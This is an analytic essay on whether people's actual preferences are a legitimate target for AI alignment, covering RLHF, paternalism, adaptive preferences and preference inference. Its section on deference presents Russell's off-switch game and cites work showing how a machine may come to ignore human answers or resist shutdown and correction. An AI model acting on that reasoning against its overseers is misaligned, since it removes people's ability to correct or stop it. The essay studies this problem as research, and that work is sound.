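# Are People's Actual Preferences a Legitimate Target for AI Alignment?

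## What it means to aim AI at human preferences

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into a technical part, how to build a system that reliably pursues a given aim, and a normative part, what that aim ought to be. The aim is the alignment target, and a system's behaviour counts as aligned if it serves that target. Developers have mostly used human preferences as the target. They collect what people choose, approve or ask for, and train systems to produce more of it. Whether this is a legitimate target depends on what a preference is, how it gets into a system, and what "legitimate" means.

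### Six possible targets

Suppose a nurse comes home from a bad shift and asks an AI assistant to write an email to her ward manager, resigning effective tonight and blaming him for last week's medication error. Her contract requires a month's notice, and she has not considered that she would lose pay by walking out. She has asked for a similar email three times this year, picked the angriest draft each time and sent none of them. She does not know that the manager is leaving for another job in three weeks. If she knew, she would stay. She knows that years of night shifts are harming her health, but she still prefers the night pay. She also knows that the manager did not make the medication error.

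A real assistant would know only some of this. Even one that knew all of it would have to decide what to serve, and it would have a different task under each of Gabriel's six candidates.

| Target | The assistant does what... | The nurse's email |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | A resignation from tonight, with the accusation in it |
| Expressed intentions | the user means it to do | A resignation that gets her away from the manager without costing her the pay |
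| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour shows she prefers | Another furious draft, since she likes having one and keeps the job |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | No email, only the news that he is leaving |
| Interest or well-being | is best for the user, objectively speaking | Advice to give up night work |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines that | Whatever else it writes, no false accusation |

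Gabriel takes them in this order because each is meant to fix a fault in the one before it. The fault in literal obedience is familiar from the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Similarly, researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An AI that serves people's intentions avoids this problem, but people can intend foolish or cruel things, and a fast-moving system may have to act where nobody has formed an intention.

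Behaviour, by contrast, can be observed in real time, and economists have long experience working with it. Gabriel grants these advantages but asks why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI system does. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they heavily discount the future. They also have preferences, some malicious, about how other people live. And people who have had little tend to want little, so a system that responds only to their wants may perpetuate past injustice. Philosophers call preferences that people form by adjusting to limited or unjust options adaptive preferences.

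More information would remove some of these errors but not all of them, because (as Hume held) a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly well about means, and still have a harmful end. The nurse, for example, already knows that her accusation is false. Well-being looks like a firmer target, because people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about what is rational to want. But stealing may be in someone's interest, and an account of one person's interests gives no rule for weighing them against another's. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles, partly because principles can make room for the other targets, as when an assistant follows its user's directions unless they would harm someone else. He acknowledges that this leaves open which principles to use and who gets to choose them.

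He raises the most objections to the target that is closest to practice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats his list and notes that existing alignment work relies heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. It also reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

### Which preferences?

AI researchers have borrowed a theory from economics in which a preference is only a ranking of two options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that this ranking might stand for a disposition to choose one option, for liking it more, or for a considered judgment that it is better overall. The three rankings can differ for the same person at the same time, so it helps to define some terms.

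A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person chooses or does, and a stated preference is one the person reports when asked. The nurse's record suggests that she prefers to keep her job, but she may well say that she wants to leave if asked. An informed preference is what she would want if she had the relevant information and had reflected carefully. Nobody can observe this directly, so someone has to estimate it by correcting the preferences she does show, and the estimate will depend on what that person counts as a correction.

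Prevailing preferences are the preferences a population holds now, in the proportions in which it holds them. If 70% of users prefer a flattering answer and 30% prefer a critical one, the prevailing preferences are that whole split, not just the majority's preference.

When people ask whether AI should serve our actual preferences, they usually mean our revealed and stated preferences, or the prevailing ones where many people are concerned, rather than what we would want on reflection. But "actual" can still refer to more than one thing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and finds it unclear which layer should have authority. The nurse, for example, currently wants both to hurt her manager tonight and to be a fair colleague over the length of her career.

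### How preferences get into a model

The best-known way to aim AI at human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict how text continues, which makes it fluent but doesn't ensure that its answers are useful. So developers have the model write two answers to each of a large set of prompts, and human raters choose the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives an answer a higher score the more likely raters would be to approve of it. Finally, the developers adjust the language model in many small steps so that its answers score higher. No one needs to read the answers at this stage, because the reward model replaces the raters.

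The rater is usually not the user, and someone paid to compare two resignation emails does not have the user's manager or contract. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that developers typically ask raters something like how well each response follows the instructions, or how harmful it is. Raters therefore judge whether a response is good of its kind rather than report a personal wish, and that judgment may have little to do with what would be good for them or for anyone's life as a whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that practitioners misdescribe their own method, because the raters' judgments are only evidence about the real target, which is a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness.

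That seems right about what developers ask for, but it is less reassuring about what the model learns, because the reward model learns only from the raters' verdicts. If raters score a confident answer above a correct one, the reward model will learn to do the same, whatever standard the developers intended.

Some developers no longer rely solely on human feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has the model critique and revise its own answers against a written set of principles during training. Those principles, *Claude's Constitution*, describe helpfulness as reflecting care for people's "deep interests and intentions", not as "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". In Gabriel's terms, the target Anthropic describes is a mixture of intentions, well-being and values, rather than whatever users or raters happen to prefer.

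### The four theses of preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the outlook behind most of this work preferentism, a term they take from the philosophy of welfare. They use it for a family of views, rather than a single theory, on which preferences represent human values and AI should satisfy those preferences. They divide preferentism into four theses and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

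One thesis concerns how people behave. According to rational choice theory, people act so as to get what they prefer, at least approximately, and a utility function can represent those preferences by giving each outcome a number, higher for the more preferred. If that is so, an observer can work back from the nurse's choices to her wants. (The models in use allow for mistakes, by treating better options as merely more likely choices.)

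Another concerns how a rational agent, human or machine, ought to choose. Under expected utility theory, the agent should weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add these up, and take the action with the highest total. Suppose a guaranteed transfer to another ward is worth 6 to the nurse, while applying for a better post gives her an even chance of 10 or 0. The application has an expected utility of 5, so she should take the transfer. Defenders of the theory cite theorems showing that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency axioms will choose as if maximising expected utility. They add that people who break the axioms are vulnerable to a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

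Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute one of the axioms, completeness, which requires an agent to rank any two options. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither without finding them equally good. Drawing on recent work in decision theory, they argue that an agent with gaps like this can still avoid the ruinous trades as long as it never accepts an offer it likes less than something it has already turned down.

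According to the remaining theses, aligning an AI system that serves one person means maximising the satisfaction of that person's preferences. If the system serves many people, it means maximising the satisfaction of their preferences in aggregate.

The question of legitimacy bears on these claims about matching and aggregating preferences, which are more independent of the other two than the word "cluster" suggests. Someone who rejects rational choice theory as a description, because they think people choose badly, can still hold that AI should get people what they prefer, provided there is a better way to find out what that is than watching them. Expected utility theory doesn't support the matching thesis either. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves point out, it covers how an agent should pursue its preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. For example, the nurse's wish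 to see her manager punished for someone else's mistake may be consistent with everything else she wants.

They accept preference-based training for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking homework, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can capture the result well enough. They object to making preferences the target for assistants that work across the whole of someone's life, and would instead align those assistants with norms suited to their role.

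### What 94 papers mean by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked how far alignment researchers hold these views by reading their papers. They began with four papers, each with over 1,000 citations, and used a scholarly database to find 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two co-authors read each paper and filled in a form of thirteen questions, such as whether the paper defines "value", whether it treats values as preferences or as principles, and whether it identifies whose values it means.

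By their count, 79% of the papers (about 74) neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% start from principles. Some form of utility maximisation appears in 87%, and 91% do not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between annotators at around 85%, but the fifteen agreement rates in their table average about 70%. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines "value", but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. Agreement was higher on preferences versus principles, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47.

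The sampling matters more because three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the papers that cite them were likely to discuss preferences and utility functions. The 82% and 87% figures therefore describe the RLHF literature and closely related work up to 2024 better than they describe alignment researchers as a whole. The sampling affects the finding on definitions less, since researchers who cite an RLHF paper can still explain what a value is.

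Some of these omissions are deliberate. Smart and colleagues quote Burns and colleagues, who say they see "No need to solve human values" before aligning a model well enough to avoid catastrophe. They also quote Ouyang and colleagues, who used RLHF on OpenAI's GPT-3 and claimed only to have aligned it with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. That claim is modest and accurate, but it makes it hard to see why that group's preferences should govern a product for everybody else.

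### Two questions in one word

Whether preferences are a legitimate target depends on whether the world would be good if AI systems met that target, and on whether a developer may impose it on people who had no say in it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) raises both issues. It argues that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, so AI that promotes them may bring about bad states of affairs. It also argues that, to keep some people from simply imposing their views on others, we need to find principles together that we agree are appropriate.

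*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes a similar distinction, taken from earlier writers on legitimacy. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe that it drew on the right group of people and counted their input properly. It has output legitimacy if its outcomes compare well with those of other known processes, look like good compromises between the groups involved, and can be checked in some way. Input legitimacy is close to the question of entitlement. Output legitimacy is a weaker test than the question about results, because a process could produce better outcomes than every known alternative and still leave the world in a poor state.

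Much of the disagreement over preferences comes from people answering different halves of the question. Some address whether aligning AI to preferences would have good results, and others address who has the right to choose the target. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) opposes alignment to aggregated preferences, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often push societies towards dysfunction and collapse. If true, this claim about results is a reason to worry about the target, but it does not show that any particular company has the right to substitute a better one.

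OpenAI explains its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with an argument about what the company is entitled to do. It has its models follow a chain of command made up of that document and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. The company says that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument leaves open whether the instructions people give will, taken together, lead to anything good. OpenAI also chose the chain of command on behalf of everyone who uses its models.

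Gabriel gives reasons to think that neither answer determines the other. Even if we became confident that we had found the true moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree with it, and evidence and argument would probably not persuade them. Building it into powerful systems would therefore mean imposing it on them, however good the results. But he also thinks wide support is not enough, because when most of a society supports a practice that is oppressive or harmful to human life, it may be necessary to build in limits that the majority did not ask for.

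## The case for serving the preferences people have

Limits on what a majority can ask for are easier to accept than someone else deciding what everybody gets. Worry about the latter is behind most defences of serving people's actual preferences. These defences contain four arguments that people often treat as one, though each can hold even if the others fail. The arguments concern who knows most about a person's life, what we owe to people who choose badly, what makes a life go well, and how to keep powerful machines under control.

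Economists call the general position consumer sovereignty, a term William Hutt introduced in the 1930s for the principle that people's own choices should determine what producers make for them. Applied to AI, the principle treats the user as the customer and the system's behaviour as the product.

### People know their own circumstances

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He concluded that when society interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle this week, and no central planner could gather it in time. Prices let people adjust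 without having all this knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and everyone who uses tin economises, without needing to know why it is scarce.

The argument for AI is that decisions should rest with whoever has the most relevant knowledge, and people usually know the most about their own lives. An AI system should therefore do what a person chooses, not what its designer thinks is best for her. The case of the nurse and her resignation email gives this argument some support, because a developer who writes a rule against drafting furious resignations does not know that she writes them to calm down and never sends them.

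But people don't know everything about their own lives. Mill himself made an exception for education in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), because he thought those who need it most usually want it least. The nurse knows how tired she is, but an assistant that has read her contract may know more than she does about her notice period. Hayek's planner was ignorant partly because he was far away, and a system with access to someone's messages, calendar and bank records is not. It will still miss anything that isn't recorded, so Hayek's argument still holds, but it is weaker than it was in 1945.

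Hayek's argument is also narrower than it first appears, because he wanted people to make the choices themselves, which is how their knowledge gets used. A system that acts on a prediction of what the nurse would choose skips that step. The argument therefore favours telling her about the notice period and letting her decide.

### Overriding a choice is paternalism

Even if an AI knew better than a person what was good for her, many people would object on grounds of respect if it overrode her preferences. Competent adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. A system that gives them what is good for them instead of what they asked for violates that entitlement, so an AI should serve people's preferences even where it could improve on them.

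The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person against their will, on the claim that this will benefit or protect them. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes two reasons to oppose it. The practical reason is that a policy of allowing paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The other is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whatever its consequences. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds both kinds of reason in Mill and argues that the practical one can only establish a presumption against paternalism. He thinks even the value of free choice permits some paternalism. Mill would not let a man sell himself into slavery, and Dworkin draws from this the narrow principle that we may interfere with someone to preserve a wider range of freedom for that person.

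Many opponents of paternalism accept what Arneson calls the soft version, which allows interference only when a person's choice was not substantially voluntary. For example, if a drunk user dictates a resignation letter at night and asks an AI assistant to send it, holding the letter until morning is soft paternalism, but it would be hard paternalism if the user were sober and knew what he was doing.

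An assistant can decline to give people what they want, though, without overriding them. If it declines to write the nurse's false accusation, she can still type it herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current account, paternalism involves some limitation on a person's freedom or autonomy, and its exact boundaries are contested. Declining to help seems to limit a person only when they have no other practical way to do the thing, as might happen if most people dealt with their bank and their employer through one assistant. And if the assistant declines for the manager's sake, it isn't being paternalistic, because its reason isn't the nurse's own good.

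So the argument from respect is better at ruling out certain treatment than at supplying a target. It counts against blocking people, deceiving them or quietly swapping their request for another. But a developer could accept all of that and still aim the system at users' well-being, pursued only by means they would allow. (Some defenders of deference add that it keeps the developer neutral between ways of life, which is a separate claim.)

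### Preferences and a good life

The argument from welfare does give alignment a target. Its first premise is that nothing is good for a person unless it connects with something she cares about. Its second is that her preferences, taken together, capture what she cares about. It concludes that her life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied, and that a system built to benefit her should therefore satisfy them.

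Preference theory has an advantage over the view that only pleasure matters. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and many people say they would refuse to plug in. A preference theorist can explain that these people want to actually write a novel or raise a child, and the machine would only make them feel as if they had.

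But people's preferences range too widely for welfare to consist in satisfying them. In an example from Derek Parfit, you meet a seriously ill stranger on a train and strongly want her to recover. You never hear of her again, and years later she recovers. Your preference has been satisfied, but it is hard to believe that your life has gone any better. Preferences can also rest on mistakes, like the nurse's wish to get away from a manager who is about to leave anyway. Defenders can restrict the theory to preferences about one's own life, or to the preferences one would have if well informed, but the second restriction abandons the preferences people actually have.

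In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects attempts to define welfare in terms of preferences, but proposes that preferences are evidence of welfare. People often want things because they believe those things will be good for them. When those beliefs are accurate, their preferences are a good guide to what would benefit them.

A person's choice is good evidence of what is best for her when she is choosing for her own benefit, knows the relevant facts, and isn't subject to a distortion such as addiction or a misleading presentation of the options. Someone choosing a lunch she has eaten many times meets all three conditions. Someone choosing a pension from a forty-page brochure may not know the relevant facts. A parent who gives up a promotion to stay near a child's school is not choosing for her own benefit, so her choice is weak evidence of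 what is best for her, though it may be a good choice.

Two critics think this account is incomplete. Alexander Sarch, in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015), argues that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence available. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, argues that the evidential account supports preferences no more than any other measure of well-being. When the measures conflict, policy-makers do not know which to follow. AI developers can easily face the same problem. Suppose users open a companion app every night but say in surveys that it makes them feel worse. Both facts are evidence about their welfare, and Hausman's account has no general rule for choosing between them.

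I would put less weight on this than Hersch does, because the conditions for good evidence partly determine which evidence to trust. If the users mostly open the app when they are exhausted, and say the next day that they wish they hadn't, that is a reason to suspect a distortion and trust the survey. But not every case will have such clues.

There is also a practical case for using preferences. Joe Edelman, in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, grants that revealed preferences have well-documented problems as a guide to what benefits people, but notes that they are simple, robust, detailed and available in every domain. Any alternative source of information would have to match these advantages. A developer might therefore start with preferences, but this practical case gives them no special authority once a better source is available.

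### Opportunity without coherent preferences

All of this assumes that people have settled preferences, but their choices are often inconsistent. In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) defends consumer sovereignty without that assumption. He starts from the premise that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. Roughly, an economy does well by his criterion if people can get whatever they might want and be willing to pay for at the time. He has in mind a person who treats her past and future choices as her own, even when they conflict, and does not ask anyone to rescue her from them.

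A man who will pay £10 for a concert ticket every morning and sell it back for £6 every evening can lose £4 a day to a trader. It is hard to say whether the trades satisfy his preferences, because he has no stable ranking of the ticket against the money. But a second trader will notice the profit and offer to sell at £9 and buy at £7, and others will narrow the gap further until it only just covers the cost of trading. The man can then still change his mind every day, at very little cost. Sugden models an exchange economy in which rational traders compete in this way for profits from nonrational consumers, and shows that its equilibrium satisfies the opportunity criterion.

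In his later book, *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that everyone has an interest in having more opportunity rather than less, whether or not their decisions reveal well-ordered preferences. *Taking psychology seriously* treats this as a step in the right direction but insufficient, since people can have many options and still feel controlled by whoever arranged them. It draws on self-determination theory, a body of psychological research on people's need to experience their actions as their own.

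Sugden's result also depends heavily on competition. If a single assistant decides which options a person hears about, no rival can narrow the gap, and an option she never hears about is hardly an opportunity. His argument therefore supports systems that keep many options open and make it easy to switch between them. A system that learns what she usually picks and shows her nothing else could satisfy her preferences very well and still fail his criterion.

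### Adaptive preferences

Opportunity matters all the more because people's preferences depend on the options they have had. Jon Elster's example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster considered such preferences irrational because an unconscious process produces them. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen cites a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, and Sen did not believe the widows were healthier. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) makes a similar case, describing severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who did not think of themselves as malnourished.

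In their capability approach, Sen and Nussbaum judge a person's life by what that person is able to do and be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that writers often cite adaptive preferences as a reason to reject happiness as an account of well-being. Adaptive preferences raise the same problem for preference satisfaction. If a woman has stopped wanting medical care because she never expected to get it, a system that satisfies all her remaining preferences will not make her life go well.

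Adaptive preferences also seem to weaken the argument from respect. If they aren't really the person's own, overriding them is at most soft paternalism, which many liberals already accept. Serene Khader resists this step. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines adaptive preferences as ones that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that do not support flourishing, and that we believe people might change after scrutinising them and living in better conditions. On this definition, a preference can be adaptive without being irrational or unconscious.

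One of her examples is a woman who risks exposure to HIV rather than anger her husband by refusing unprotected sex. Khader thinks the woman is protecting her income and physical safety, and has made a reasonable choice among terrible options, though an observer might conclude that she cares little about her health or cannot stand up for herself. Her choice shows how she ranks those options, but not what she would choose if she had her own money. Khader also argues that people with adaptive preferences usually still want what is good for them in other parts of their lives. Treating their autonomy as defective is disrespectful and overlooks the ways they already resist.

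Khader still thinks that public institutions should intervene. They should start from a vague and minimal idea of flourishing and work out with the people concerned what it means for them and what would have to change. The reviewer objects that Khader is too quick to infer what these preferences are from which responses to them would be disrespectful, since it could be wrong to treat someone as lacking autonomy even if she does lack it. This objection seems right. Khader also concedes that people who really do not want to flourish are a hard case for her view.

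Even so, on Khader's account the examples count much less against the argument from respect than against the argument from welfare. They count heavily against the welfare argument because she defines adaptive preferences by their conflict with flourishing. But a system can decline to treat a woman's choice as proof that her life is going well without treating her as incapable of choosing. It can ask her what she would do if she had other options and help her find some, though a reward model that receives only a choice between two answers can't ask her this.

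### Can demand express moral values?

Someone who accepts all this might still worry that a system serving people's preferences would serve their selfishness. In February 2024, Matthew Barnett (2020) predicted in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a running thread of forum posts, that if developers solve the main safety and coordination problems, AI will serve the revealed preferences of the people alive at the time. He thinks those preferences are mostly about themselves, their families and their friends. For example, he says people might conclude after long reflection that hurting animals is wrong, but they feel little pressure to reflect and continue to buy meat.

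Michael St. Jules replied in the same thread that Barnett overstates the gap between what people buy and what they endorse. He argued that most people probably think eating meat is fine, so their purchases match their current values, even if those values might later change. He also pointed out that people press their moral views on companies through demand, boycotts, law and regulation. Many companies boycotted Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and campaigns led many to commit to buying only cage-free eggs, although few consumers were buying them.

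The egg example supports St. Jules's broader claim, but it also shows a problem with learning values from purchases alone. Shoppers' spending conflicted with the pressure on companies, so a system that looked only at purchases would have missed the moral concern. St. Jules also noted that Twitter's hate speech policies changed under Elon Musk, apparently because of his own views and despite the loss of some users and advertisers, so what a company does doesn't always reflect public demand.

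Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection, that giving even a modest share of income to altruistic causes could matter a great deal. He guessed that billionaires give perhaps 10%. Barnett answered that the other 90% can do harm that the 10% doesn't make up for, as when a society builds factory farms and spends a little on reducing the suffering in them. Greenblatt expected such side effects to matter less as technology improves, since the cheapest way to make meat would eventually involve no animal suffering. None of them offered much data. The exchange does show that demand can reflect moral values, but how much it reflects them depends on which behaviour a system counts as demand.

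### Deference as a safety measure

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Russell worries that if a capable machine is instead given a fixed objective that is slightly wrong, it will have a reason to prevent anyone from correcting the mistake, because it can't achieve the objective if it is switched off. His argument does not depend on people choosing well for themselves.

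He illustrates this with a robot, Robbie, that is about to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie doesn't know how much she will like the hotel, and considers every value from −40 to +60 equally likely. If Robbie books without asking, the expected value is the average, +10. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. But it can also propose the booking and give Harriet the chance to switch it off. There is a 40% chance that the hotel is bad for her and she switches Robbie off, which gives a value of 0, and a 60% chance that the hotel is good for her and she lets Robbie book it, which gives an average value of +30. Proposing the booking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, more than either alternative.

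*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, gives the general result. If *u* is the unknown value of the action to the human, and the human will allow the action exactly when *u* is positive, then deferring is worth E[max(*u*, 0)]. This is never less than E[*u*], the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of doing nothing. It is strictly greater than both whenever the machine gives some probability to *u* being positive and some to it being negative.

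The result depends on Harriet knowing what she wants. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, whether the hotel is good or bad. If she wrongly rejects a good hotel, she gets 0, and if she wrongly accepts a bad one, she gets an average of −20. Waiting for her answer is then worth 18(1 − *p*) − 8*p*, or 18 − 26*p*, which is less than the +10 from acting at once when *p* is more than about 31%. A machine that estimates that people are often mistaken about their own preferences can therefore have a reason to ignore them.

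A machine's uncertainty about people's preferences can also run out. Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that once a machine has learned everything it can from people's reactions, it has no further reason to defer to them, even if it is still wrong about what they want. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showed that errors in the machine's model of its human's preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command, making it less willing to accept correction when it most needs it.

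Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Russell as a proponent of the preference-based approach who acknowledges the problems of antisocial preferences, changing preferences, and inferring preferences from behaviour. He also uses "preference" to mean much more than a click or a purchase. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films of whole future lives, in as much detail as necessary, and saying which life she would rather have. Nobody has ever made that choice, and a person's answer could differ greatly from what she asks an assistant for tonight.

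The reason for deferring also doesn't depend on preferences being the target. If Robbie were trying to find the best hotel for Harriet and were unsure which it was, it would have the same reason to wait for her answer, as long as her answer was good evidence of what was best for her.

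## What choices and ratings show about what people want

In Russell's hotel example, Robbie can learn from Harriet's answer because Russell stipulates that she lets a booking go ahead exactly when it is good for her. Nobody can stipulate how real people choose, so a system that learns from them has to start with an assumption about it.

To infer what people want from their choices, a researcher records some choices, assumes a model of how choices depend on wants, and looks for the wants that would make those choices most likely if the model were true. Most of the difficulty lies in the assumed model.

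### From a choice to a number

AI researchers mostly use a model called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c. U(c) is the utility of picking it, and E[U(c)] is the expected utility, which allows for uncertainty about the result. The exponential function, exp, turns any number into a positive one. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get a probability we divide the exponential for one option by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. β measures how closely the person's choices follow the expected utilities. If β is 0, the person picks at random, and the larger β gets, the more reliably they pick the option with the highest expected utility.

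Suppose a woman picks a doughnut over a salad at lunch 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. According to the Boltzmann rule, those odds equal exp(β × gap), where the gap is the doughnut's utility minus the salad's. So β × gap = ln 4, or about 1.39. Her choices determine only this product, so the gap depends on which β the researcher assumes.

| Assumed β | Utility gap | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
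| 1 | 1.39 | She prefers the doughnut and sometimes slips |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | She prefers it by ten times as much, but chooses very carelessly |
| −1 | −1.39 | She prefers the salad and tends to pick what she wants less |

All three rows predict the same 80%, so watching her buy more lunches won't help to tell them apart.

The difference between the first two rows is often harmless, because multiplying every utility by ten leaves their order unchanged. It matters when people choose more carefully in some settings than in others. Suppose the same woman takes a window seat over an aisle seat 90% of the time. If β is 1 for both choices, the seat matters more to her than the lunch (2.20 against 1.39). But if she chooses lunch quickly, with a β of 0.5, and seats carefully, with a β of 2, the lunch matters more (2.77 against 1.10). An assistant that could get her only one of the two would need to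 know which matters more to her.

Reward models use a close relative of this rule, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for them. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with r in place of expected utility and β set to 1. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters pick one resignation email over another 80% of the time, the scores should end up about 1.39 apart. Setting β to 1 fixes the units of the scores, but it also assumes that raters tend to pick the better answer and are equally reliable on every prompt.

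### Any want can fit any behaviour

In the doughnut example, only β was uncertain. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lets everything about the chooser vary. It describes a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The person's behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R). An observer sees π and wants to know R.

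They prove that for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour, π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. More observation can't help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also cite an earlier result that, whatever a system does under this kind of ignorance, some reward function makes its shortfall from the best achievable outcome at least half the worst possible shortfall.

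Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. One is that the woman at the counter wants nothing and her planner simply outputs what she does. Another is that she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does at every moment. Either explanation needs only a few more lines than the shortest program that produces her behaviour, and no explanation that reproduces her behaviour can be much shorter than that program.

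A sensible explanation, in which she likes doughnuts, cares about her health and gives in when she is tired, has to include the size of each bias in each situation. For example, one experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include how much the digits changed each price. These details make the sensible explanation more complex, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. A preference for simplicity also can't separate that explanation from its opposite, in which she wants the reverse of everything and her errors are reversed too, because reversing both adds almost nothing to the program.

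Some of these claims are better supported than others. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits. Their claim that the absurd explanations are among the simplest assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments. The sign-flip doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is the most worrying case because a system with the sign wrong would work against the person it was meant to serve.

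Nobody thinks the woman hates doughnuts, but Armstrong and Mindermann give a more realistic example, in which Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two motives are opposites here, yet both lead her to call. We could watch her play when she knows his cards, but as they point out, we would need many assumptions about people to interpret what we saw.

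### Why the missing assumptions are normative

Certain assumptions would rule out the absurd explanations. We could assume that people get what they want more often than chance would predict, that they make more mistakes when rushed, or that later regret is some evidence of a mistake. We could also assume that a social security number is never a reason to pay more for wine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more general assumption, resource rationality, under which many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and attention. They think this may avoid the problem that simplicity leaves unsolved. It seems to count against the sign-flipped explanation, since reliably picking the worst option takes as much work as finding the best one. It also gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought.

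Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because they define what counts as approximately rational and nobody can derive them from observation alone. Calling a choice a mistake means the person would have done better to choose differently. If a man pays double for a branded painkiller with the same active ingredient as a cheaper one, one observer might think he wants pain relief and is wasting money. Another might think he wants the reassurance of a familiar box and is getting it. They could agree about every purchase he will ever make and still disagree about whether he is making a mistake.

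People also disagree about what rationality requires. In the 1970s Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break the rules of expected utility theory. Participants differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

We can still hope to infer what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observation. In one experiment from *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had fixed in advance. A model in which observers update a continuous range of beliefs about an agent's preferences described the predictions better than models that sort agents into types.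 But it is less clear that people have definite preferences, as these agents did.

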